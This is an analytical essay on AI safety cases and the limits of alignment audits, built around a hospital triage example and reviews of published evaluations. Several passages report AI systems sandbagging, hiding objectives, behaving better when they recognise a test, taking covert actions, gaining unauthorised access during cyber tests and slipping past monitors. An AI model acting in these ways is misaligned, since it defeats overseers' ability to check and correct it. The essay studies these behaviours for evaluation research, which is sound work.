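The developer cannot test the model on a working hospital, so it needs proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for those steps. The tasks should be easier than the real attack. If every system capable of the attack would also pass the tasks, a system that fails them is incapable of the attack. That inference does not hold if a dangerous model could fail for other reasons, such as because the tasks require an unrelated skill like handling an unfamiliar file format, the testers gave the model poor tools, or the model did not try.

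The last step is to compare the model's score with a threshold. Suppose the experts judge that any system able to carry out the attack would solve at least 12 of 20 exercises, and the model solves five. Users may later find better prompts and tools, which the developer estimates could raise the score by at most four within a year. The score would then be at most nine, still below 12, so the argument holds for that year. If the estimate were eight, the model could reach 13 and the argument would fail, even with the same test result.

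In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the allowance covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, plus further training that uses over 10% of the original computing effort. Once improvements exceed the allowance, the developer has to write a new case. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as an annual chance of at least one in ten million that an event kills 1,000 or more people. Twenty exercises cannot show that the risk is below that level, so the argument depends almost entirely on the experts' judgement that models below the threshold are that safe. A safety case has to justify that judgement separately. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that it would be sufficient.

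### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt any claim, piece of evidence or step in a safety case. If the hospital's records show that 4% of urgent patients missed an early appointment last month, the top claim is probably false. If the supplier's engineers saw the test letters while they were improving version 3.2, the accuracy test no longer supports claim 2, though that claim may still be true.

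The nurse may also catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones, because a vague letter that misleads the assistant could well mislead the nurse too. If the nurse catches only 30% of the assistant's real misses, 3.5% of urgent patients will miss an early appointment, and the top claim fails even though the trial was run honestly. Planting real mistakes from version 3.2 instead would help answer this defeater.

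Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby doubt that testing alone can justify very high confidence, and they built a method called Assurance 2.0 to address such doubts. It aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) explains how reviewers can apply the method. Reviewers check that the lower claims imply the higher one, look for doubts, called defeaters, at every step, and write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. If a defeater remains, somebody has to assess the risk it leaves and openly accept that risk.

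Reviewers also weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By that measure, the nurses' training certificates add almost nothing to claim 3, but the trial could add a great deal. Suppose the trial's result would occur 80% of the time if claim 3 were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Seeing that result would multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 16.

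### How doubts add up

A safety case can be weak even when the evidence for each claim is strong. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of each of its five claims, and its doubts about them are independent. The probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of all five, the hospital would have to be about 99% sure of each.

The five claims are probably not independent, because the consultants' judgement of what counts as urgent affects the accuracy test, the nurse's trial and the monthly checks. If all the hospital's doubts came from one shared assumption, the claims would be either all true or all false, and the probability that all five are true would be 95%. If no two claims could fail at once, it would be 75%. Only an analysis of what the claims have in common can narrow this range.

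These percentages are also hard to obtain. The hospital cannot copy them from a 95% confidence bound, because that is not a degree of belief. The result also depends on how the author draws the tree. If the hospital split each claim into two and assigned 95% to each of the ten, the product would fall to 60% with no change in the evidence. The top claim can also be true even if a premise is false. If the nurse corrected only 55% of missed letters but the assistant caught 97% of urgent ones, fewer than 2% of urgent patients would stay in the routine pile.

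Researchers have proposed more sophisticated ways to calculate confidence, some of which represent shared causes explicitly. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed these proposals in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a technique with an example that gave a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Graydon and Holloway then constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible answers, and concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

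Barrett and colleagues likewise gave no numerical weights in their review of a real AI safety case. They used five verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. The main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results applied in use, and more careful multiplication would not settle them. Simply multiplying the probabilities is still useful for showing that a conclusion may not be well supported even when each of the five claims behind it is.

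### An outside review of DeepMind's case

The safety case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed comes from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The case's top claim is that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case covers use inside the company.

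The argument starts from a risk model in which a scheming AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. The proxy tasks, five testing stealth and eleven testing situational awareness, are meant to show that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

Because lacking either ability would be enough, this structure can be stronger than a chain of necessary claims. If DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacked stealth and 80% sure that it lacked situational awareness, and the doubts were independent, it could be 96% sure that the model lacked at least one. But the doubts are not independent, because both branches assume that the model did its best in the tests. If it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, both sets of results would be misleading. Barrett and colleagues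 include among their main concerns that sandbagging has not been ruled out.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but they found the top claim too vague to review as written. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

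The reviewers also disputed the risk model. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need comparable stealth to cause it. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

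CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion limit. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that sabotage is different because a saboteur has to hide their intent. But CrowdStrike shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and the DeepMind paper supports its contrary premise with little more than an analogy to human employees.

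The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did badly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use. They said the safety case should specify what behaviour would invalidate it, because developers are trying to improve some of the same abilities, since a model that understands its situation is also a more useful assistant.

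The review has several limits. DeepMind had little involvement, so hazard analyses that the reviewers reported missing may exist inside the company. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or regarded it as research. One reviewer, Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, and some of the reviewers' complaints are about departures from its recommended format, but the undefined harm and the unclear boundary would be serious faults in any format.

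### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

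*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The documentation has to cover how the developers train the model to be aligned, contain it and monitor it. Another member of the team then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice-president of research, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must begin a plan to pause all the affected runs.

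These rules make the search for defeaters part of the decision, and any one leader can stop a run without persuading the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. Auditors are also supposed to have enough access to check the case, which would help outsiders only if the auditors were independent.

A written dissent also requires people who feel free to disagree. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company made their former colleagues afraid to speak by dismissing them. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of an employment dispute, but any company that asks its staff to argue against its plans runs the risk that they will be afraid to do so.

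By November, safety cases had moved closer to ordinary practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company has introduced them and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. Outsiders cannot judge the arguments without seeing the cases.

### Whether AI safety cases deserve the name

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Both Buhl and colleagues and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommended safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues say this reason doesn't hold if the AI versions omit what those industries do.

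Hazard analysis is often missing from AI safety cases. Safety engineers normally begin by describing a system and its surroundings and listing the ways it could cause harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then remove the hazard or reduce the risk. In Britain they continue until the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would take effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The safety case then documents and defends that work. AI safety cases tend to start instead with the question of whether a model has a particular dangerous capability. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues limited their framework to catastrophes, with billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage.

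The hospital's case shows why the starting point matters. Someone who began with the assistant's abilities would probably write claims 2 and 3. They would need to ask how an urgent patient could miss an appointment to think of a lost fax page or a full clinic, which lead to claims 1 and 4.

The other omission is the use of the safety case throughout a system's life. Conventional engineers begin the case during design and keep revising it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because no test flight crashed. They argue that most AI safety cases come at the end of development and amount to a claim that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. They also object to splitting the case into separate documents, such as one for the first stage of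 training alone, because decisions at one stage affect the others.

Earlier in 2026, Lee and colleagues explained why the older method does not transfer easily to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A hospital may also depend on a model that another company can update without warning. Lee and colleagues concluded that AI safety cases need continual updating and more statistical reasoning. This partly supports Feakins and colleagues' demand that safety cases be used throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues had already noted that some industries write the case before development starts, and that AI developers could use one to decide whether to begin training. OpenAI now attempts something similar in its guidelines.

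The objection about hazard analysis seems right, and developers could meet it without understanding neural networks any better. Barrett and colleagues found the same gap in DeepMind's published case. The demand for evidence from development is harder to satisfy. An engineer can calculate how well a thicker blade will withstand a bird strike, but no developer can calculate as precisely how a change in training data will affect a model's tendency to deceive. As one example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk, but the developer would first need to know what the remaining scheming could lead to in use.

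### Cases written to confirm safety

A thorough format does not help if the people writing a safety case have already decided that the system is safe. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that engineers had missed the danger when they drew up its safety case between 2001 and 2005. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for about thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

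Feakins and colleagues call safety cases "paper safety" when they merely rubber-stamp a decision. They report a related criticism from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that writing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if the people writing the case are willing to record evidence against their own system, and a supplier that has already promised the hospital a delivery date has a strong reason not to look for such evidence.

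Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues later suggested that reviewers consider a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence examined and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. It still makes sense to assign someone to argue that the system is dangerous, as OpenAI does with its written dissent and Barrett and colleagues did with their counter-cases.

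Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues cite a review that found little empirical evidence of their effectiveness and a survey in which most practitioners considered them effective. The practitioners' opinion deserves some weight, but the people who prepared the Nimrod case might have shared it in 2005. Better evidence is hard to collect because major accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes its equipment, training and inspections too. If accidents then decline, researchers cannot easily tell which change was responsible.

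Testing whether safety cases help people find faults would be easier than testing whether they prevent accidents. Researchers could plant the same faults in the evidence for several AI systems, give some reviewers a safety case and others the same documents without the argument, and count the faults each group finds. This could show whether writing out the argument helps a reviewer notice, for example, that a check that catches 60% of planted errors may not catch 60% of real ones.

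## How far behavioural tests can show that a model is aligned

The claims in the hospital's safety case all concern ordinary mistakes. Suppose the supplier offers an upgrade that also books appointments and writes to family doctors, and that its developers trained the model partly by rewarding shorter waiting lists. The model might learn to shorten the list by sending difficult referrals back with needless questions. To rule that out, the hospital needs an alignment claim, which states that the model will not act against its developers' or users' legitimate intentions, even in situations nobody has tested.

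An accuracy claim is about how often something happens in cases the hospital can sample, whereas an alignment claim is about a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. A glassmaker can test fragility by dropping a few glasses from the same batch, because a glass breaks the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen. The hospital has no such easy test. The situation that matters may first arise when the software gets a new permission, and no sample of last year's letters contains it. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently, and then even a very large number of tests is weak evidence of how it will behave in later use.

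### What a clean audit is worth

Developers look for misalignment with alignment audits, in which people or other AI models put a model into many situations and watch for unwanted behaviour. A clean audit is good evidence only if the results would probably have looked different had the model been misaligned. Bayes' rule turns that condition into a calculation:

P(misaligned, given a clean audit) = *m*(1 − *s*) / [*m*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *m*)*c*]

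Here *m* is the probability, before the audit, that the model is seriously misaligned, and *c* is the probability that an aligned model passes. The audit's sensitivity, *s*, is the probability that it detects a problem if there is one. Suppose *m* is 5% and *c* is 95%.

| Sensitivity of the audit | Probability of misalignment after a clean audit | After a failed audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 49% |
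| 0.2 | 4.2% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 0 | 5.2% | 0% |

If an audit detects 90% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones, a clean result makes misalignment about nine times less likely. If it detects only 20% of misaligned models, a clean result changes that likelihood very little, though the developer could publish the same result in both cases. If it detects only 5%, misaligned models pass exactly as often as aligned ones, so a clean result provides no evidence of alignment.

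The last row is an extreme version of Navaie's worry that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This requires a misaligned model to pass more reliably than an aligned one, perhaps because it takes more care to look good. Even then, a pass raises the probability of misalignment only from 5% to 5.2%, so the bigger problem is that the developer has paid for an audit and learned almost nothing.

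The 5% is invented, and people disagree widely about the real figure. Someone who starts at 30% would end at about 4% after the sensitive audit but at 27% after the weak one. A sensitive audit can therefore settle some disagreements that a weak one leaves unresolved.

Repeating a weak audit helps only if each repetition can miss a problem independently of the others. Ten independent audits, each with a sensitivity of 0.2, would lower the probability from 5% to about 0.9% if all ten were clean. But if a model passes the first audit because it recognises artificial situations, it will probably pass the other nine for the same reason.

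The share of released models that are misaligned also depends on what the developer does after a failed audit. Suppose a developer audits 100 models, five of them misaligned, with a sensitivity of 0.9. If the developer discards every model that fails, about 0.6% of the released models are misaligned, as in the table. Suppose instead that the developer retrains each failing model until it passes, and that retraining a misaligned model removes the problem half the time and otherwise only hides it from this audit. The released models then include 2.25 with hidden problems and 0.5 that the audit missed from the start, so about 2.8% are misaligned. The developer can reduce this effect by holding back some tests until all retraining is finished.

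An unknown detection rate also distorts counts of bad behaviour, just as a grader that misses failures does. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that, without this rate, the audited alignment figure is only an upper limit on true alignment. If detection gets worse as AI systems grow, the audited figure can stay level while true alignment collapses.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted problems

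Nobody can measure an audit's sensitivity on ordinary models, because nobody knows which of them are misaligned. Researchers therefore train a known problem into a model, give the model to auditors who have not been told what the problem is, and count how often the auditors find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. Three successes in four attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, a range that includes both sensitivities in the worked example. All four teams examined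 the same model, so the result provides little evidence about other problems.

Larger tests became possible once AI agents could do the auditing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in an open model, including flattery, a secret loyalty to one country's interests and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They trained four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess, which made 56 models. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

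| Models and tools | Investigations that found the behaviour | Probability of misalignment after a clean audit, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All models, chat only | 35.5% | 3.5% |
| All models, best tool | 58.0% | 2.3% |
| Easiest quarter of models, average of all tools | 51.3% | 2.6% |
| Hardest quarter of models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 4.1% |

The last column applies the earlier formula and again assumes that 95% of aligned models pass. The experiment can't test that assumption because every model in it had a planted behaviour. The agent also had an advantage over a real auditor because it knew there was something to find. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and stopped after a fixed amount of work, so a stronger auditor with more time might do considerably better.

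Detection rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17. Chat alone also rarely revealed a model that gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. With a tool that generated many varied conversations, the agent found that behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of the models with the weaker training against confession. A developer who quotes one sensitivity figure for an audit should therefore say which problems it covers. The hospital is worried about a model that misbehaves only when the waiting list is long, which is closer to the narrow kind of behaviour that chat alone tends to miss.

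Auditors do even worse against people who are trying to fool them. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divided researchers into a red team and a team of auditors. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on some capability tests. The other three were harmless, though the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, because they missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 they would have got by flipping a coin for each model.

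Those errors include false alarms, which the formula treats as rare. Taylor and colleagues chose not to calculate a detection rate, because they had only ten models, counting a practice round, and one team of auditors. Their most encouraging finding was that training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. However, this training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

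### Whether planted problems resemble natural ones

A sensitivity measured on planted problems applies to real audits only if the planted problems are about as hard to find as the ones that arise by accident. *Three types of model organism*, a short post, distinguishes worst-case, constructed and natural models. Worst-case models make the auditor's job as hard as possible, constructed models simply contain the behaviour researchers want to study, and natural models develop the behaviour through realistic training. The sandbagging game used worst-case models, so its results may be too pessimistic about accidental misalignment. Most of AuditBench's models are closer to constructed ones, and results from them could be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

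Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be too easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in a way that researchers can often read, while a problem that develops over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely through the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small models by seven methods, then looked for signs of them in the models' internal activity using interpretability tools. How easily the tools detected a behaviour depended strongly on the training method, and the more realistic methods often made it harder to detect, which gives some support to Sheshadri and colleagues' concern.

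But planting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that make auditing harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models whose makers had given them a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversational ability had fallen to about 86% of its original level, and some could no longer explain a decision because they had learned to answer only yes or no. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules by a different method, which undid much of the damage. The models whose general abilities recovered most also became easier to read with one of the nine interpretability tools.

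These results point in opposite directions, so nobody can yet correct a planted-problem score by a standard amount. Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model with a planted problem matches the original in knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and internal activity look normal. They tried this on models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. A hospital would have more reason to trust an audit that finds biases like these in otherwise normal models than one that finds a tendency to flatter.

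Natural failures provide a small check. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests with a misconfigured internet connection. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company's staff came across a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. A search of 481 million transcripts then found all four and no others as serious. The first search therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents, and Anthropic learned this only because someone was assembling the records for a different purpose.

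Anthropic wrote in the system card it published with Claude Mythos 5 that the model was roughly as well aligned as an earlier one but sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The system card had correctly identified the tendency, but readers could not have inferred from it that the tendency would appear in about a fifth of these runs. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version cited the incidents and raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", a change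 in the direction Bayes' rule implies.

### When a model recognises the test

Planted problems also provide little evidence about a model that behaves well because it has noticed the audit. Anthropic explains that noticing is easy because an automated auditor has to invent the company, files and software tools in each scenario, and these often contain details that reveal they are fake. Researchers used to measure the problem by counting how often a model wrote that it suspected a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

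Anthropic now also uses interpretability tools to look for unspoken recognition of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the resulting figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator studied the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and an AI judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activity connected recognition of the test to a particular choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

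This is a stricter standard than suspecting a test, so 43% is worrying. But the choice might be harmless, such as explaining an answer more fully, and the AI judge may see connections that aren't there. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of the direction or size of any change in the model's behaviour caused by recognising a test. Readers therefore can't tell how much to discount the good results.

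One cautious response is to discard the affected transcripts. If 1,000 independent transcripts contain no misbehaviour, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. Discarding the affected 43% leaves 570 transcripts and raises the bound to about 0.5%. This increase would matter little if the discarded transcripts were a random selection. They probably aren't, because a scenario that offers a model a dramatic opportunity to do harm is easier to recognise as a test than a routine task is. The remaining transcripts may therefore provide little evidence about the situations that matter most.

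A better response is to alter the model's recognition of tests and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes such an experiment, as summarised in *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*. The model recognised tests without mentioning it in about 29% of sessions. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model co-operated slightly more with misuse and was slightly more deceptive. This is the kind of measurement cheema wants for Mythos 5.2. It suggests that the earlier model's audits made it look somewhat better behaved than it was, though suppressing internal activity may have side effects.

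Evaluators without access to a model's internals can tell it that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts an agent to cheat, adding a sentence that said the task belonged to a benchmark measuring the behaviour of agents. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task that nobody had designed to tempt it. The experiment took a couple of days, the main comparison used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in recognisable tests is much weaker evidence about Fable 5.2 than the same rate would have been about Fable 5.1.

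A model that recognises a test does not always perform better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was for. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective and telling it the wrong one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

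These findings conflict with peralice's less than they seem to. The sentence peralice added announced a test and came close to naming the objective. A model that correctly identifies what the examiner wants can supply it, while one that misidentifies it may fail a test even if it would have behaved well in the same situation in real use. The two studies used different models, so this explanation needs testing. For now, evaluators have no general rule for adjusting a score, because they don't know in advance whether the model's recognition of the test has raised or lowered it.

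Some models recognise a test and misbehave anyway. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes an evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Muse Spark named Apollo in its written reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed. Recognising a test mostly weakens the evidence from good results, because a failure like this is still strong evidence of a problem.

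### What the anti-scheming study established

A model's recognition that it is being tested also makes it hard to tell whether a treatment for misalignment has worked. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, describes training models to read a short set of principles against covert action and to reason about them before acting. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user, at a rate of 13% before the training and 0.4% after it, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

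The trained models still misbehaved when the researchers searched harder for failures. The models also often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested for alignment. The researchers altered this reasoning and found that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They therefore could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

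Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 40% of the evaluations as tests, its measured rate is 12.8%. If training only makes it recognise all of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, while its rate in real use stays at 20%. The training in the actual study may well have done much more. To find out how much, the researchers would need to compare models before and after training in situations that the models take to be real.

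Evaluators can get closer to such situations by building tests from real use, as OpenAI did when it replayed ChatGPT conversations with a newer model. Developers could also make tests harder for models to recognise. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the case for this rests heavily on intuition. Removing these descriptions would also not help with scenarios that look artificial even to a model that has never read about them.

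### Whether good behaviour carries over

A model may learn to behave well only in the kind of situation it met in training, even if it doesn't recognise when it is being tested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) examined this problem in older Claude models, using a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training models on cases resembling the test improved their scores on it but not their results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

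The experiment is encouraging for alignment training, because some of the training's effect carried over to situations very unlike those it covered. It also shows that how much a test differs from the training matters as much as the score. A perfect score on dilemmas that resemble the training data might mean only that the model has learned those dilemmas. The same score after training on something quite different is better evidence of a general disposition. A developer who cites an alignment score should therefore publish how closely the training resembled the test and add a result from an audit that played no part in training.

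Transfer in one experiment also does not guarantee transfer elsewhere. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, observed that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model's behaviour may also depend on the other agents it works with. Suppose an agent never cheats when it works alone, but starts to cheat after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. An audit that tests one agent at a time would pass this agent because it doesn't cheat alone, and would miss the cheating it does in a team.

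The operating conditions in an alignment claim therefore have to specify which other agents the model will work with and what it will see them do. If the hospital's upgraded assistant negotiates appointments with another clinic's software, the hospital needs to test the two together, and also test the assistant with a version of that software that breaks the rules. Developers increasingly deploy agents in teams, so they can no longer treat single-agent tests as the norm.

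### What interpretability and visible reasoning add

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a model that has good intentions from one that is behaving well for the moment, but evidence about what happens inside the model might. For instance, an agent could take a destructive action because it misunderstood something, but interpretability work on Mythos 5 indicated that the model represented such actions as transgressive while it was taking them. That finding rules out misunderstanding, which the developer needs to know to choose a remedy.

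Internal evidence helps an auditor only if it catches misaligned models that behavioural tests miss. Suppose a model passes a behavioural audit with a sensitivity of 0.2, leaving a 4.2% probability that it is misaligned. If an internal check would flag 60% of the misaligned models that pass the audit and 10% of the aligned ones, passing this check as well lowers the probability to about 1.9%.

Interpretability tools have a mixed record. On the easiest quarter of AuditBench's models, the five tools together raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. One tool, which breaks internal activity into recognisable topics, raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from one in 16 investigations to eight in 16. But on the models most strongly trained against confession, the tools made the agent slightly less successful on average, and overall the best methods relied on conversation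 alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful evidence, pursued misleading signals or could not turn a correct clue into a correct guess. In the sandbagging game, internal measurements correctly pointed to one guilty model but also implicated harmless ones, and the auditors did not know which readings to trust. Auditors can use a surprising internal signal as a reason to investigate further, but they can't yet conclude from the absence of one that a model is aligned.

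Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If a model writes that it intends to hide something, that is evidence auditors might never have got from its final action. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence, because a model may leave out what influenced it. The reasoning is most useful when a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing down the steps, because a complicated plan to deceive would then have to appear in the text.

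That condition is becoming less common. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers are pursuing those improvements for other reasons, so the trend will probably continue.

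The institute also told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated environments, and recent models got past a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than earlier ones did. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's written reasoning. A developer who cites reasoning with no signs of misalignment as evidence of alignment therefore has to measure how much each new model can do without writing its reasoning down. A measurement from last year's model would probably overstate how much of the new model's reasoning auditors can see.

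## A published alignment argument examined

Audits, interpretability and written reasoning are each incomplete evidence of alignment, so a developer that makes an alignment claim has to combine them in an argument. One of the most detailed public attempts is the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), published the same day, notes that the report runs to 186 pages and discloses a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic calls it Model 2 and uses it only internally. The report mainly assesses these two models as they stood on 15 July.

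The misalignment argument covers only catastrophes. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to one: half-hearted work on safety research, targeted sabotage of that research, hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for later models, escape from the company's computers, unauthorised operation inside them, sabotage at other AI developers, and interference in the decisions of major governments. An assistant that sent difficult referrals back to family doctors to shorten a waiting list would fit none of them. The hospital therefore couldn't use Anthropic's rating as evidence that its own assistant is aligned.

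### Misalignment as a property of a computation

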